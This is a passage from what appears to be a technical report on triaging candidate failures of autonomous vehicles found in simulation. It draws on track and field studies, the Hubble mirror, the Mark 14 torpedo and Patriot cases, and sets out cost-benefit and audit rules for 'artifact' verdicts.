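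On the track, 5 of the 8 runs of the two cases that failed in simulation were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The exception was a near miss in case M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

The simulator clearly had some predictive value. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as 5 of 8 against 1 of 15 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the 95% interval for 5 of 8 runs from about 25% to 92%, and even that is too narrow because the eight runs come from only two test cases. Both cases produced an unsafe run on the track, but with a sample of two, the share of simulated failures that can do so could be as low as 16%.

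It probably also helped that the team sampled scenarios at random and took both failures from the main cluster. An optimizer that minimizes the margin would be more likely to pick scenarios where the simulator is wrong, so fewer of its failures might recur on hardware.

The failures on the track also had different causes. Fremont and colleagues used the recorded data to attribute the collision to perception, because Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. They attribute the other unsafe run of the same case to the planner, which alternated between yielding and overtaking. As with replay in a second simulator, matching outcomes are not enough to confirm a particular failure.

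Even the collision leaves some doubt, because Apollo might have detected a real person sooner than the dummy, although the manufacturer designed the dummy to look like a person to the car's sensors. A tester could check this safely by parking the car and recording a person and the dummy at the same distances.

### Virtual and real tests of a weeding robot

*The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) compares two separate test campaigns on the same software for Oz, a 120-kilogram robot that pulls weeding tools between rows of vegetables. Its manufacturer, Naïo Technologies, tested a new software version in real fields, while researchers at the French laboratory LAAS ran it five times in each of 80 randomly generated virtual fields. The researchers did not see the field results until the final comparison, so these could not influence their analysis. Their simulator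 ignored friction between the wheels and the ground, because a more accurate model needed too much computing power.

The 23 navigation failures in five field sessions came from five problems. The virtual tests revealed two of them: a faulty U-turn function, which caused 15 of the failures, and a poor rule for steering when the robot loses sight of a row. They also reproduced a third, slow alignment at the start of a row, but the oracle did not flag it until the researchers added a check. The virtual tests missed the other two. In real fields, the software sometimes detected one row marker as two, which never happened with the simulator's crisp images. The simulator's simplified wheels did not reproduce a skid that made the robot stop outside the field's limits.

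The virtual tests revealed one genuine problem that the field tests had missed. The robot's U-turns sometimes took up more space than allowed. The field operators had not measured the turns, so the robot may have overshot in the field tests too. Naïo confirmed the problem and changed the conditions of use to leave more room.

The simulation also introduced two kinds of spurious failure. The simulator left out engine braking, so the robot appeared to go too fast downhill, and a fault in the simulation scripts sometimes made it appear to stop late after reporting an error. The researchers switched off the speed check to avoid the first kind, so their tests could no longer catch genuine speeding.

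The late stops affected 14 of the 192 failed runs, or 7%. That share is low partly because the software was so faulty that 48% of all runs failed. If Naïo had fixed enough faults that only four runs still failed for genuine reasons, the same 14 late stops would make up 78% of the failures. A mature military system is closer to this hypothetical case.

### Drones and legged robots

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone system by changing its flight mode at awkward moments, such as when a pilot tries to take control during take-off. Out of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 failed, and the team sorted these failures into 11 types, three of which were mistakes in the oracle. The team tested six of the other eight types on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. In one of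 these, the drone switched back and forth between landing and continuing its mission until the pilot intervened to prevent a crash.

The two failures that did not recur both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. Chambers and colleagues plausibly conclude that the simulator models geofences poorly, but timing could also explain the difference. In simulation, a program sent the pilot's command after a set delay, whereas in the field one person watched a screen and told the pilot when to flip the switch. Another failure in the same study occurred in every simulated run when the command came within a second, in 65% of runs when it came after one to five seconds, and in none when it came later. With such a narrow window, flipping the switch late could prevent a genuine failure from recurring.

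The 95% interval for 4 of 6 runs from 22% to 96%, so this study doesn't narrow the range much. It does show that ordinary flying can miss a lot, because the developers had missed three of the four failures confirmed in flight during 18 months of work that included hundreds of real flights.

Other studies start with a real flight and try to reproduce it in simulation. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, took the log of a drone flying around a cargo container and used a search algorithm to adjust a simulated obstacle until the simulated path matched the real one. The two paths still differed by about 1.1 metres, close to the variation between repeated runs of the simulator. But ten repetitions of the search produced obstacles of different sizes and positions, so a matching path does not prove that the simulated conditions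 were right.

In a separate scenario, run only in simulation, the same method placed a second obstacle so that the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. The accurate simulation of the container flight gives some confidence in the simulator, but that flight was uneventful, and a drone that hesitates between two obstacles may behave quite differently.

MazraehKhatiri also adapted the method for ANYbotics, a company that makes four-legged inspection robots. After field tests revealed two new types of failure, the company's engineers used the method to build simulated tests intended to reproduce them. The same check would be useful to a military team, because a simulator that cannot reproduce a known genuine failure is a poor basis for dismissing similar ones. Most of the eight engineers surveyed considered the method very valuable for choosing which physical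 tests to run, but the company kept the performance figures confidential.

In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone flew nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and in reality, with no significant difference in success rates. As with world models, similar success rates do not show that the individual failures match. For example, the drone could clip the left wall of a tunnel in simulation but the right wall in reality.

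There appear to be no comparable public results from defence ranges. Fokkinga and colleagues explain some of the difficulty: access to military data is restricted, threats and tactics keep changing, and live exercises are expensive. The recurrence rates in this section come from civilian systems, so a military team cannot use them to predict the rate for its own simulator.

### Why a clean range run does not clear a candidate

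Fremont and colleagues ran case F1 four times on the track. The car hit the dummy in one run, but stayed 4.02 and 6.19 metres away from it in two others. If they had made only those two runs, the simulated failure would have looked like an artifact.

Some of this variation may have come from the equipment. The platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically at a set time or distance, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. If that person is half a second late, a car at 10 miles per hour goes another 2.2 metres, which is nearly the whole 2.5-metre safety threshold.

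Failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions are even harder to reproduce. In an earlier example, the supply vehicle struck a pedestrian only if it started within a particular 20-centimetre band. At 25 miles per hour, it covers that distance in 18 milliseconds. If the range crew can control the vehicle's position only to within a metre either way, about one run in ten will fall inside the band. Even ten runs without a collision would then be weak evidence that the failure was a simulator artifact.

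The best remedy is to record what happened on the range and simulate that. Fremont and colleagues did this for four track runs, simulating each one five times with the pedestrian's measured timing. If the supply vehicle passes on the range and also passes in a simulation of the recorded run, the two agree, and the range run missed the conditions that cause the failure. If the simulated vehicle instead hits the pedestrian, the simulator is probably wrong. The method needs accurate logs. Even with measured timing, the simulated car's path in Fremont and colleagues' tests differed from the real one by about a metre on average. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

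Safety rules also prevent range tests of the most dangerous cases. Chambers and colleagues did not try to reproduce one failure in flight because landing in that mode could have caused a crash, and they left out another because they could not easily control satellite-navigation conditions. A range might likewise limit the supply vehicle to 15 miles per hour near a dummy. At that speed, it would stop in time even for the pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked truck in the earlier example, so the run would not test the failure at 25 miles per hour.

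Range time limits the number of attempts. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, the 29 runs needed to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in ten would take more than a day, including setup, and longer if officials rule some of the runs invalid.

Rare failures can also appear on hardware after the field tests have ended. In two virtual runs, the Oz robot drove past the end of a row. Naïo saw nothing similar in the five field sessions, but later observed rare cases in which the real robot did not detect the end of a row. Nobody had diagnosed the cause when Robert and colleagues published their results, so they did not conclude whether the virtual failures were genuine or simulator artifacts.

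When range results are inconsistent, *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) suggests going back to simpler tests, including real-world tests of single functions. Measuring the supply vehicle's brake delay on an empty road could expose an artifact without anyone having to stage the collision.

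## How real failures get dismissed as artifacts

Measuring the real brakes can also show that the simulator was accurate and the collision is genuine. But engineers who are confident that the test equipment is at fault may never measure them, and a defect their own tests revealed can reach service.

### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and announced two months later that an optical flaw kept it from focusing properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the flaw to the main mirror, which the contractor Perkin-Elmer had polished very accurately into the wrong shape.

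Opticians test a mirror of this kind with a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly curved surface look like a simple sphere. Perkin-Elmer built a new type from two mirrors and a lens. While setting the distances between them, an operator apparently reflected light off a cap on the measuring rod instead of the rod's end. The lens ended up 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the tolerance. Perkin-Elmer then used this device both to guide the polishing and to check the result, so the finished mirror appeared better than the contract required.

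Two other devices showed the error. One imitated a perfect mirror, and the team placed it under the main device to align the equipment before each test. It should have produced straight fringes, but they were distorted every time. The engineers blamed the spacing of the lenses in the imitation mirror. The other was an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, which the team used to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre. It showed the same kind of distortion in the finished mirror, and the engineers dismissed the reading because the device was less precise than the main one. They called the main device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but the investigators found no document certifying the main device.

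The older null corrector was probably less precise, but it was precise enough to detect the mirror's error, which was about 0.4 wavelengths of light. The investigators found that the older null corrector was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths and the imitation mirror to 0.14, so both could detect an error that large, even though neither could prove that the mirror met its specification. Similarly, a simulator that predicts the supply vehicle's stopping distance only to within a metre can't confirm a clearance of 20 centimetres, but its imprecision doesn't explain a 5-metre overshoot.

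The engineers also explained away each warning separately. Suppose the main device had a 1% chance of a gross error and each of the two others had a 5% chance, all independent. After one contradictory reading, there is only about a 16% chance that the main device is the faulty one, so it is reasonable to suspect the other device. After contradictory readings from both other devices, that chance rises to about 78%, because the alternative requires two separate faults.

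Measuring the lens spacing again would have settled the matter. Perkin-Elmer had designed the device to allow this at any time, but the rod made for the larger Hubble mirror was too long to insert without taking the device apart. In 1990 the investigators measured the spacing with light and then with a new rod, and both measurements showed the error. A rough independent test of the mirror would also have revealed it. Project staff believed that only a test as accurate as the mirror would be meaningful, and such a test would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly.

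The comparison with simulation is limited because these were physical tests. The distorted fringes deserved more initial trust than a typical candidate failure, since no search program had picked them out of thousands of readings. But a test team makes the same mistake if it trusts a detailed simulator over a simple one without comparing either with the vehicle.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy made a similar mistake with the Mark 14, its main submarine torpedo at the start of the Second World War. The torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in a history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, explains how years of testing missed this.

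The torpedo's depth control and the recorder that checked it both measured depth by water pressure. Both sat where the pressure differed from that at the torpedo's true depth, so they made the same error and agreed. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which gave an independent measurement. But nets don't hang straight in a current, and when the two methods disagreed, the Bureau trusted the recorder. Two simulators with the same physics engine can also agree because they share an error.

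Other tests could not have revealed the depth error. In practice firings, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target so that neither would be damaged. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the Navy counted these tests as successes because the torpedoes did pass under the ships. A torpedo running 10 feet too deep would have passed the test just as one at the right depth would, so the oracle (the rule for deciding whether a test passed) was wrong. The practice heads also became less realistic as the Bureau made the real warheads heavier.

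A clear warning came in 1938, when half of the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off California failed to work properly, and many came up with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. Maintenance may well have been poor, but that didn't rule out a second cause.

In June 1942, the submarine USS Skipjack fired a torpedo set to run at 10 feet into a net off Albany, Australia, and it cut a hole at 25 feet. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* reports that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance at first rejected this and similar results because of how the torpedoes were balanced. On 1 August, after more complaints and net tests, the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedoes ran 10 feet deeper than set.

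Correcting the depth then exposed another defect. Torpedoes that had been passing too far below their targets now reached them, but many still did not explode because the exploder was also unreliable. A simulator fault can hide a later failure in the same way. If the supply vehicle always hits a parked truck because the simulated brakes are faulty, the run ends before the vehicle reaches the pedestrian. Once the maintainers fix the brakes, the team has to rerun the old scenarios, including the ones it closed as artifacts.

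According to the Bureau's history, the cause was officials' "misplaced confidence" in their own past work, not an attempt to hide their errors, and reports from the fleet were often contradictory. Honest engineers can therefore dismiss a real defect for years when the evidence is mixed.

### Failures that do not recur

When submarine crews first missed easy targets, officials could blame each miss on an erratic torpedo or poor aim. Only repeated misses made those explanations hard to believe. Test teams face the same difficulty with possible failures that do not recur, because the evidence for each one seems too weak to pursue.

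In the earlier example, a candidate that started with even odds still had a 38% chance of being genuine after five clean reruns. A team might reasonably set aside one such candidate. If it sets aside ten with unrelated causes, it should expect about four to be genuine, and the chance that all ten are artifacts is less than 1%. If all ten share one cause, that chance is 62%, but a single diagnosis would settle all of them. In both cases, the group justifies more effort than any one candidate would. The same applies to candidates that the backward algorithm has rejected, because those rejections also mean only that a limited search found nothing.

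### Conditions that nobody expected

A team can also dismiss a failure because the conditions seem unrealistic. Realism filters do this automatically by rejecting scenarios unlike past data. If the system's use changes after the data were collected, the filters may reject conditions it now faces.

The US Army met this problem in 1991 with its Patriot air defence system, in field data rather than test data. The congressional auditors' report *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992) explains that a Patriot radar predicts where an incoming missile will appear next and looks only there. The prediction depends on the system's clock, and a rounding error in the time calculation grew the longer the computer ran. The search area had shifted by 55 metres after 8 hours and by 687 metres after 100 hours.

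On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They confirmed the fault and released corrected software five days later, but they did not do the simple calculation of how long a Patriot could run before it became useless. The system lost its target at a shift of 50%, and the shift grew steadily with time, so the limit was about 20 hours. A message to users on 21 February warned of "very long run times" but gave no figure. Restarting the computer every few hours, which took only 60 to 90 seconds, would have removed the error.

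On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software arrived the next day.

The Army's assumption had a basis, because Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours at each site. Records of that kind of use would contain no 100-hour runs, so a filter built from them would probably reject such a run as unrealistic. In Saudi Arabia, however, the batteries stayed in place to protect airfields and ports. US commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the Army had few records of its own that could have corrected the assumption.

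A tester who doubts that a scenario is realistic would do better to ask whether the vehicle's next mission could produce it than whether the recordings contain it. If a failure depends on an unusual condition, it also helps to calculate how extreme the condition has to be, because users can compare "fails after 20 hours" with their own logs, which they can't do with "fails after very long run times".

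### Reviewers, deadlines and contracts

Reviewers who see mostly artifacts have good reason to expect another one. Their feedback is also misleading, because they learn within days that they wasted work on an artifact but may not learn for years that they dismissed a genuine failure.

Yet the two mistakes have very different consequences. Suppose that a diagnosis takes two days of an engineer's time, and that a missed failure later takes 200 days to repair, leaving aside any injuries. A diagnosis is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a genuine failure is above 1%. In the first example of search bias the chance was 7.6%, so the team should investigate every candidate. But about 12 of every 13 investigations will end in an artifact, which could easily make the engineers want to stop.

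Familiarity may have had a similar effect at Perkin-Elmer, where the distorted fringes appeared at every test. Some people in the division that made the mirror remained deeply concerned, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had formally raised this outside the division.

Money and deadlines made this harder. The estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, and the project was at risk of cancellation. Late in the work, an advisory group urged simple tests for gross errors, but nobody seems to have done them. After the polishing, the company dropped a final data review and reassigned the team to save money. Its quality inspectors reported to the project manager, who was responsible for the schedule. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project, apparently also saw problems raised at reviews as signs of bad management, which gave managers a reason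 to settle doubts quietly.

Military contracts can give a company a stake in whether a failure is judged real or an artifact. If one company writes the autonomy software and another maintains the simulator, a verdict of "artifact" makes the repair the simulator company's job. The software company then has a reason to prefer that verdict, especially if a payment depends on passing the test, and the simulator company has a reason to prefer the opposite one. This can matter even if both companies are honest, because an engineer who wants a particular answer may stop looking once the evidence seems to support it.

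### Impossible triggers and real defects

Testers are most tempted to dismiss candidate failures in which the simulator did something impossible. Suppose a coordinate fault moves the supply vehicle's measured position 40 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. The planner calculates that the vehicle has left the road and steers hard to return to it, and the vehicle hits a pedestrian. No vehicle moves sideways at 400 metres per second, so the tester reports the coordinate fault and closes the case as an artifact.

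The jump was an artifact, but the planner's response may be a defect. The planner accepted a position the vehicle could not have reached and acted on it at full speed. Judging the trigger and the response separately helps. Every cell in this grid describes a run that the oracle labelled a failure.

| | Sound response | Unsound response |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible trigger** | A person steps out 3 metres ahead. The vehicle brakes at once but cannot stop. The collision was unavoidable from that point. | A person stands in plain view 30 metres ahead. The vehicle brakes too late. The failure is genuine. |
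| **Impossible trigger** | A simulated person appears from nowhere 3 metres ahead. The vehicle brakes at once but cannot stop. The tester can discard the run. | The measured position jumps 40 metres. The vehicle swerves into a pedestrian. The tester should look for a possible trigger with the same effect. |

The argument for keeping the case in the last cell open has four premises:

1. The planner never receives the world itself, only data about it.
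2. Its response depends on those data and on its own stored state, whatever caused them.
3. Something that can happen in service could produce the same data and the same stored state.
4. The vehicle could have responded safely.

If all four premises are true, the real vehicle has a defect that could cause a collision in service, even though the simulated event that exposed the defect could never happen. The first two premises describe how such software works, and the fourth can be checked with an avoidability test, but the third needs evidence. For a position jump, the obvious possibilities are jamming, which drowns satellite-navigation signals in noise, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. Either could cause a large error in the measured position, and an enemy would have good reason to attempt both.

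A developer can object that any software fails on sufficiently absurd inputs, and that no team could handle them all. Each added check is also more code that can go wrong. For example, if a vehicle's position estimate drifts in a tunnel, a check that rejects every large jump in position could make the vehicle ignore a correct reading when it leaves.

This objection is right about most absurd inputs, but it doesn't justify closing a case without considering the third premise. Testers need to ask whether a possible trigger could put the software into the same internal state. Jamming, for example, might not. The simulated jump might have arrived with a flag that marked the position as reliable, while a jammed receiver on the real vehicle would report that it had lost its signal. If the planner slows down whenever it receives that report, jamming would not cause the swerve. Spoofing still might,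 because a receiver that accepts a false signal may mark the position as reliable.

Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, turn this question into a procedure. The project was funded through a US Army office, and its method has four steps:

1. Send unusual values to one software module until it fails.
2. Reduce the failing input to the few values that matter, and learn a rule that describes them.
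3. Vary the whole system's external inputs, and see which of them affect those values.
4. Use an optimizer to look for external inputs that satisfy the rule and so cause the failure.

In a demonstration on a small wheeled robot called Husky, the module that plans the robot's path crashed if the product of two numbers in a map update was negative or very large. That looks like an input only a tester would send. But an optimizer found that ordinary destinations in one strip along the lower edge of the map produced such numbers and crashed the planner. Random testing of the right external inputs would need an estimated 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting that strip.

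An important weakness of the example is that Husky's original software ignored those map updates, and Katz and colleagues had to modify it before the updates had any effect. No external input could cause the crash in the original software, so a developer would have been right to give it low priority. That decision would have become wrong if a later version of the software used the updates.

A search that finds no external trigger is also weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the simulator leaves out the cause. For example, an optimizer cannot discover that spoofing triggers the swerve if the simulator doesn't model spoofing. The fourth step is itself a failure search, so any trigger it finds in a simulator is another candidate that needs checking.

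Fixing the software is sometimes easier than settling whether a failure is real. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of sending abnormal values to 17 systems, including uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles, as part of a Pentagon testing programme. It analyses more than 150 of the bugs found. Simple checks on single values would have prevented 58 of these, checks that related values agree would have prevented another 40, and only 14 would have got past both.

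One of the robots tested whether its speed was over a limit. When the speed was "not a number", a special value that programs store after an undefined calculation, the test was always false, so the robot kept accelerating. A one-line check for that value would prevent this, whatever caused the undefined value.

Hutchison and colleagues also found that 42% of the bugs they could classify needed only one faulty value in one field of one message. They infer that such inputs are likely in operation because they are so close to normal ones. That doesn't quite follow, because a message can differ from a normal one in a single value and still be impossible if nothing in the real system can produce that value. But one corrupted measurement could be enough to trigger these bugs, so the tester does not have to imagine an unlikely combination of faults.

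In another case, they reported that an input could send a robot arm to an extreme negative angle and make it collide with the robot's own base. The developers ignored the report because they considered the input implausible. They fixed the bug only after accidentally triggering it on the real robot a few weeks later, which seriously damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm. This single anecdote doesn't show how often "implausible" reports turn out to matter, but in this case the developers had failed to imagine a possible trigger.

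Passing a test with an impossible trigger doesn't show that a system can handle a plausible one. A planner that rejects a 40-metre jump in position may still follow a spoofed position that moves by half a metre each second, because each step looks normal. The tester has to check that case separately.

### Failures that the rules exclude

Test rules sometimes allow officials to leave a failure out of the results. In military reliability scoring, a "non-relevant" failure is one that doesn't count against the system, typically because the test equipment or mishandling caused it. On a test range, officials might declare a run a "no test" if a target drone flew the wrong path, and the run would then count as neither a pass nor a failure.

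Both rules are reasonable. A test equipment failure provides no information about the system, so it would be unfair to count it against the contractor. If a pedestrian dummy starts late, the run does not test the intended scenario and should not count, whether the vehicle passes or fails.

Excluding failures can have a large effect on a system's reliability score. A system that fails 10 times in 1,000 hours averages 100 hours between failures. If scorers rule four of those failures non-relevant, the average rises to 167 hours. The higher figure is correct if the test equipment caused all four, but misleading if scorers excluded some because nobody could explain them, since poor diagnosis then improves the score.

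"No test" rulings also bias the results if officials look for irregularities only after a failure. Suppose the supply vehicle fails 30 of 100 range runs, and half of the passed runs and half of the failed runs contain an irregularity, such as a late dummy or a gust of wind. If officials cancel every irregular run, 15 failures remain in 50 runs, and the failure rate is still 30%. If they examine only the failed runs, they cancel 15 failures and no passes. That leaves 15 failures in 85 runs, or about 18%, even though every cancelled run did contain an irregularity.

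A rule that excludes failures outside the specified conditions is reasonable for a product with predictable use, but in war the enemy chooses some of the conditions. If the specification assumes working satellite navigation, scorers could exclude every failure under jamming without breaking the rule.

The main null corrector's classification also weakened the checks on Hubble. It counted as standard test equipment, not flight hardware, so the strict requirements for documentation and review did not apply. The investigators concluded that management should have upgraded its classification, since the mirror's shape depended entirely on the corrector. A simulator can likewise get too little review if a project examines the autonomy software closely but treats the simulator as an ordinary tool.

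### When officials accept a failure but do not fix it

Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. Earlier tests had shown related problems. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) states that past exercises and tests had shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the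 Secretary of Defense, found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

In these accounts, officials knew that the identification problems were real and not artifacts, but did not act on them. Better diagnosis would therefore not have been enough.

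The scale of the war made even rare errors dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and 60 Patriot units were in the field. If one sortie in 20,000 ended in a friendly-fire engagement, there would be about two in the whole campaign. A series of 29 flights on a test range would have had only about a 0.15% chance of producing one.

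## Deciding, recording and auditing verdicts

Officials seldom hear about failures that a triage team has closed as artifacts, so they rarely get to decide whether to fix them. The team's verdict is therefore often final, and the team needs a way to decide when it has checked enough to give one.

### When another check is worth its cost

It makes sense to investigate a candidate further if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

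Here *p* is the chance that the candidate is genuine, *r* is the chance that the next check would reveal a genuine failure, *L* is the loss if the military fields the system with the failure, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check would prevent. The earlier comparison of a two-day diagnosis with a 200-day repair was a simple version of this rule, with *r* equal to 1.

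Suppose the supply vehicle hits a pedestrian in simulation, and the team thinks there is a 5% chance that the failure is genuine. A range test would cost $40,000 and have a 60% chance of revealing the failure if it is genuine. Fielding the vehicle with a genuine failure would lead to a loss of $20 million. The test is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 million = $600,000, or 15 times its cost.

The test would be worthwhile for any *p* above 0.33%, or about one in 300. This low threshold helps because *p* is hard to estimate. In the first example of search bias, *p* was 7.6% or 46%, depending on the assumed simulator error. Both figures are far above 0.33%, so the team can order the test without settling which is right.

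A severe failure can be worth checking even when it is unlikely to be genuine. If the vehicle carries munitions and a collision could cause a $500 million explosion, a candidate with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being genuine justifies spending up to $300,000 on a check. If the worst outcome is a $100,000 repair, a candidate with a 50% chance of being genuine justifies only $30,000, which would not cover the range test.

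If the test finds nothing, the team can apply the rule again with a lower *p*. After one clean test, *p* falls from 5% to 2.1%, and a second test is worth $247,000. A third is worth $100,000, a fourth $40,300, which is barely more than it costs, and a fifth only $16,000. These figures assume that each test has an independent 60% chance of revealing the failure. In practice, a second test with the same dummy on the same dry road would probably miss whatever the first one missed, so a different kind of check is usually better value.

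Dividing *r* by *c* shows which check to try first. If measuring the brakes on an empty road costs $5,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing the failure, the result is 6 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 1.5 for the range test. Some checks, such as the Patriot calculation that nobody did, cost almost nothing, so they are worth doing even when the chance of a problem is tiny.

*L* should be an average over the system's service life, because the vehicle may never meet the situation or may meet it every week. It should also be lower if a later test would probably catch the failure. The rule leaves out the chance that a check will expose a simulator fault that is causing hundreds of other artifacts.

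### Pricing deaths and escalation

Putting a price on a death is difficult and, to many people, offensive, but the team often needs only a rough figure. When *p* is 5%, the $40,000 range test is worthwhile for any loss above $1.3 million, so an official who values a life at $5 million and one who values it at $15 million would both order it. They would disagree about a candidate that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being genuine and could kill five people. The test would then be worthwhile only for a loss above $67 million, and they would put the loss at $25 million and $75 million respectively.

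Escalation is harder to handle. An autonomous boat that rams another country's patrol vessel could conceivably start a war. If the loss is $100 billion and *p* is one in a million, the range test is worth $60,000 and the team should run it. If *p* is one in a hundred million, the test is worth $600. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so the calculated value just reflects the tester's guess at *p*.

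For such outcomes, it would be better for officials to agree in advance on a short list of events, such as firing at the wrong target or entering foreign waters. Any candidate failure that could lead to one of these events would get a fixed set of checks whatever its estimated probability, and no tester could close it alone. The list has to stay short, since almost any military failure could conceivably lead to a war.

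The government should set *L*, because a contractor may pay for the check while soldiers and civilians bear the loss. It should set *L* before the search starts, so that nobody can choose a figure to suit a particular candidate.

### What an "artifact" verdict should prove

A candidate does not become an artifact because the team has run out of worthwhile checks. An "artifact" verdict is a claim about the simulator, and whoever makes it should have to support it in three steps:

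1. Name the fault in the simulator and give evidence that it exists.
2. Correct the fault and show that the failure disappears.
3. Run the search again in the corrected simulator.

Without the first step, "artifact" can just mean that nobody could explain the failure. An unchecked suspicion, like the one Perkin-Elmer's engineers had about the imitation mirror, would not meet this standard.

Testers must base the correction on a measurement, because raising the simulated tyre grip far enough would make many collisions disappear without proving anything about the real vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) similarly bars testers from validating a simulation with the data they used to create, fit or train it. A team that sets the brake delay from ten range runs should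 therefore check the corrected simulator against other runs.

The third step is necessary because a correction can move a failure instead of removing it. In the earlier braking example, the simulated brakes responded half a second late, and the vehicle hit a pedestrian 16 metres ahead. If range data show that the real delay is 0.1 seconds, the vehicle in the corrected simulation stops in 15.6 metres and the original collision disappears. But a new search would soon test a pedestrian at 15 metres, whom the vehicle would hit at about 6 miles per hour. The simulator's brake delay was wrong, but a team that stopped after the second step would have missed a collision that may well be genuine.

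Testers can apply the same standard to the other ways of closing a candidate. To call a scenario invalid, they should name the physical or operating limit it breaks. To blame the oracle, they should write the corrected rule and run it on old cases, including known failures, to make sure it still catches those failures.

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss a candidate failure as an artifact, because a wrong dismissal usually ends the investigation, whereas developers who receive a false failure will keep studying it and may discover the mistake. But they may change the software first, and a vehicle that brakes hard for imaginary pedestrians is dangerous in a convoy. Developers therefore also need evidence before they make a risky change, but the candidate failure can stay open while they look for it.

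### The cost objection and the "undecided" category

A test manager could object that meeting this standard would take too long. In the earlier example, 924 of 1,000 candidates were artifacts. At two days each, proving that they were all artifacts would take one engineer about eight years and delay work on the genuine failures.

Grouping failures greatly reduces the work. If 300 collisions depend on the brake delay, measuring and correcting it once may remove most of them, and a program can re-run the whole group overnight. The team can mark the rest "undecided" instead of working out a proof or claiming to know more than it does.

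Candidates marked "undecided" can end up being ignored as if they had been dismissed. To prevent this, each one needs a named owner, a review date and a note of the evidence that would settle it, such as a measurement of brake delay on wet gravel. New range data, a new simulator version or a change in the vehicle's mission should also trigger a review. On the review date, the owner has to settle the case or explain to someone more senior why it should stay open.

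The undecided cases should also go to the official who approves the system for use. If there are 200, each with a 3% chance of being genuine, the official is accepting about six real failures. The official might then limit the vehicle to 15 miles per hour in villages until someone has measured the brakes.

### Auditing the dismissed candidates

Even a careful team will dismiss some genuine failures, and an audit can estimate how many. The auditor draws a random sample of the dismissed candidates and investigates each one thoroughly. Sorokin and colleagues did something similar with the scenarios their classifier had kept out of the detailed simulator.

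If a team has dismissed 400 candidates and 3 of a random sample of 60 prove to be genuine, the rate in the sample is 5%. The estimate for all 400 is therefore about 20 genuine failures, including the 3 already found. Because the sample is small, the 95% range for that total runs from roughly 4 to 56.

That interval is wide, but it may not affect the decision. Even at the lower end, each dismissed candidate has about a 1% chance of being genuine. With the costs in the first example, a range test would still be worth $120,000, three times its price. But testing the other 340 candidates would cost $13.6 million, so the team should first fix the three defects and re-run all the dismissed candidates in simulation. Those that no longer fail were probably caused by the same defects, which leaves fewer to investigate.

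Even if the audit had found no genuine failures among the 60 cases, the pile of 400 could still have contained about 19, at the 95% confidence level. To be 95% sure that the pile contained fewer than four, the auditor would have to recheck 211 cases and find none.

Auditors miss failures too. If they detect only 60% of genuine failures, finding three suggests that there were five in the sample and about 33 in the pile. The team can measure this detection rate by adding known genuine failures to the sample without telling the auditors which they are.

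An audit sample of dismissed candidate failures has to be random within each group, but the sampling rate can differ between groups. An auditor might recheck every dismissed candidate that could have killed someone and one in ten of the others. Sorting the results by the original reason for dismissal also helps. If all the mistakes came from cases closed because they "did not recur", the team should reopen every case closed for that reason.

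### Records and independent review

An auditor can only recheck a case if the team kept enough information to run it again.

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the autonomy software, simulator, maps, scenario generator and oracle | A failure may disappear after an update that nobody has connected with it |
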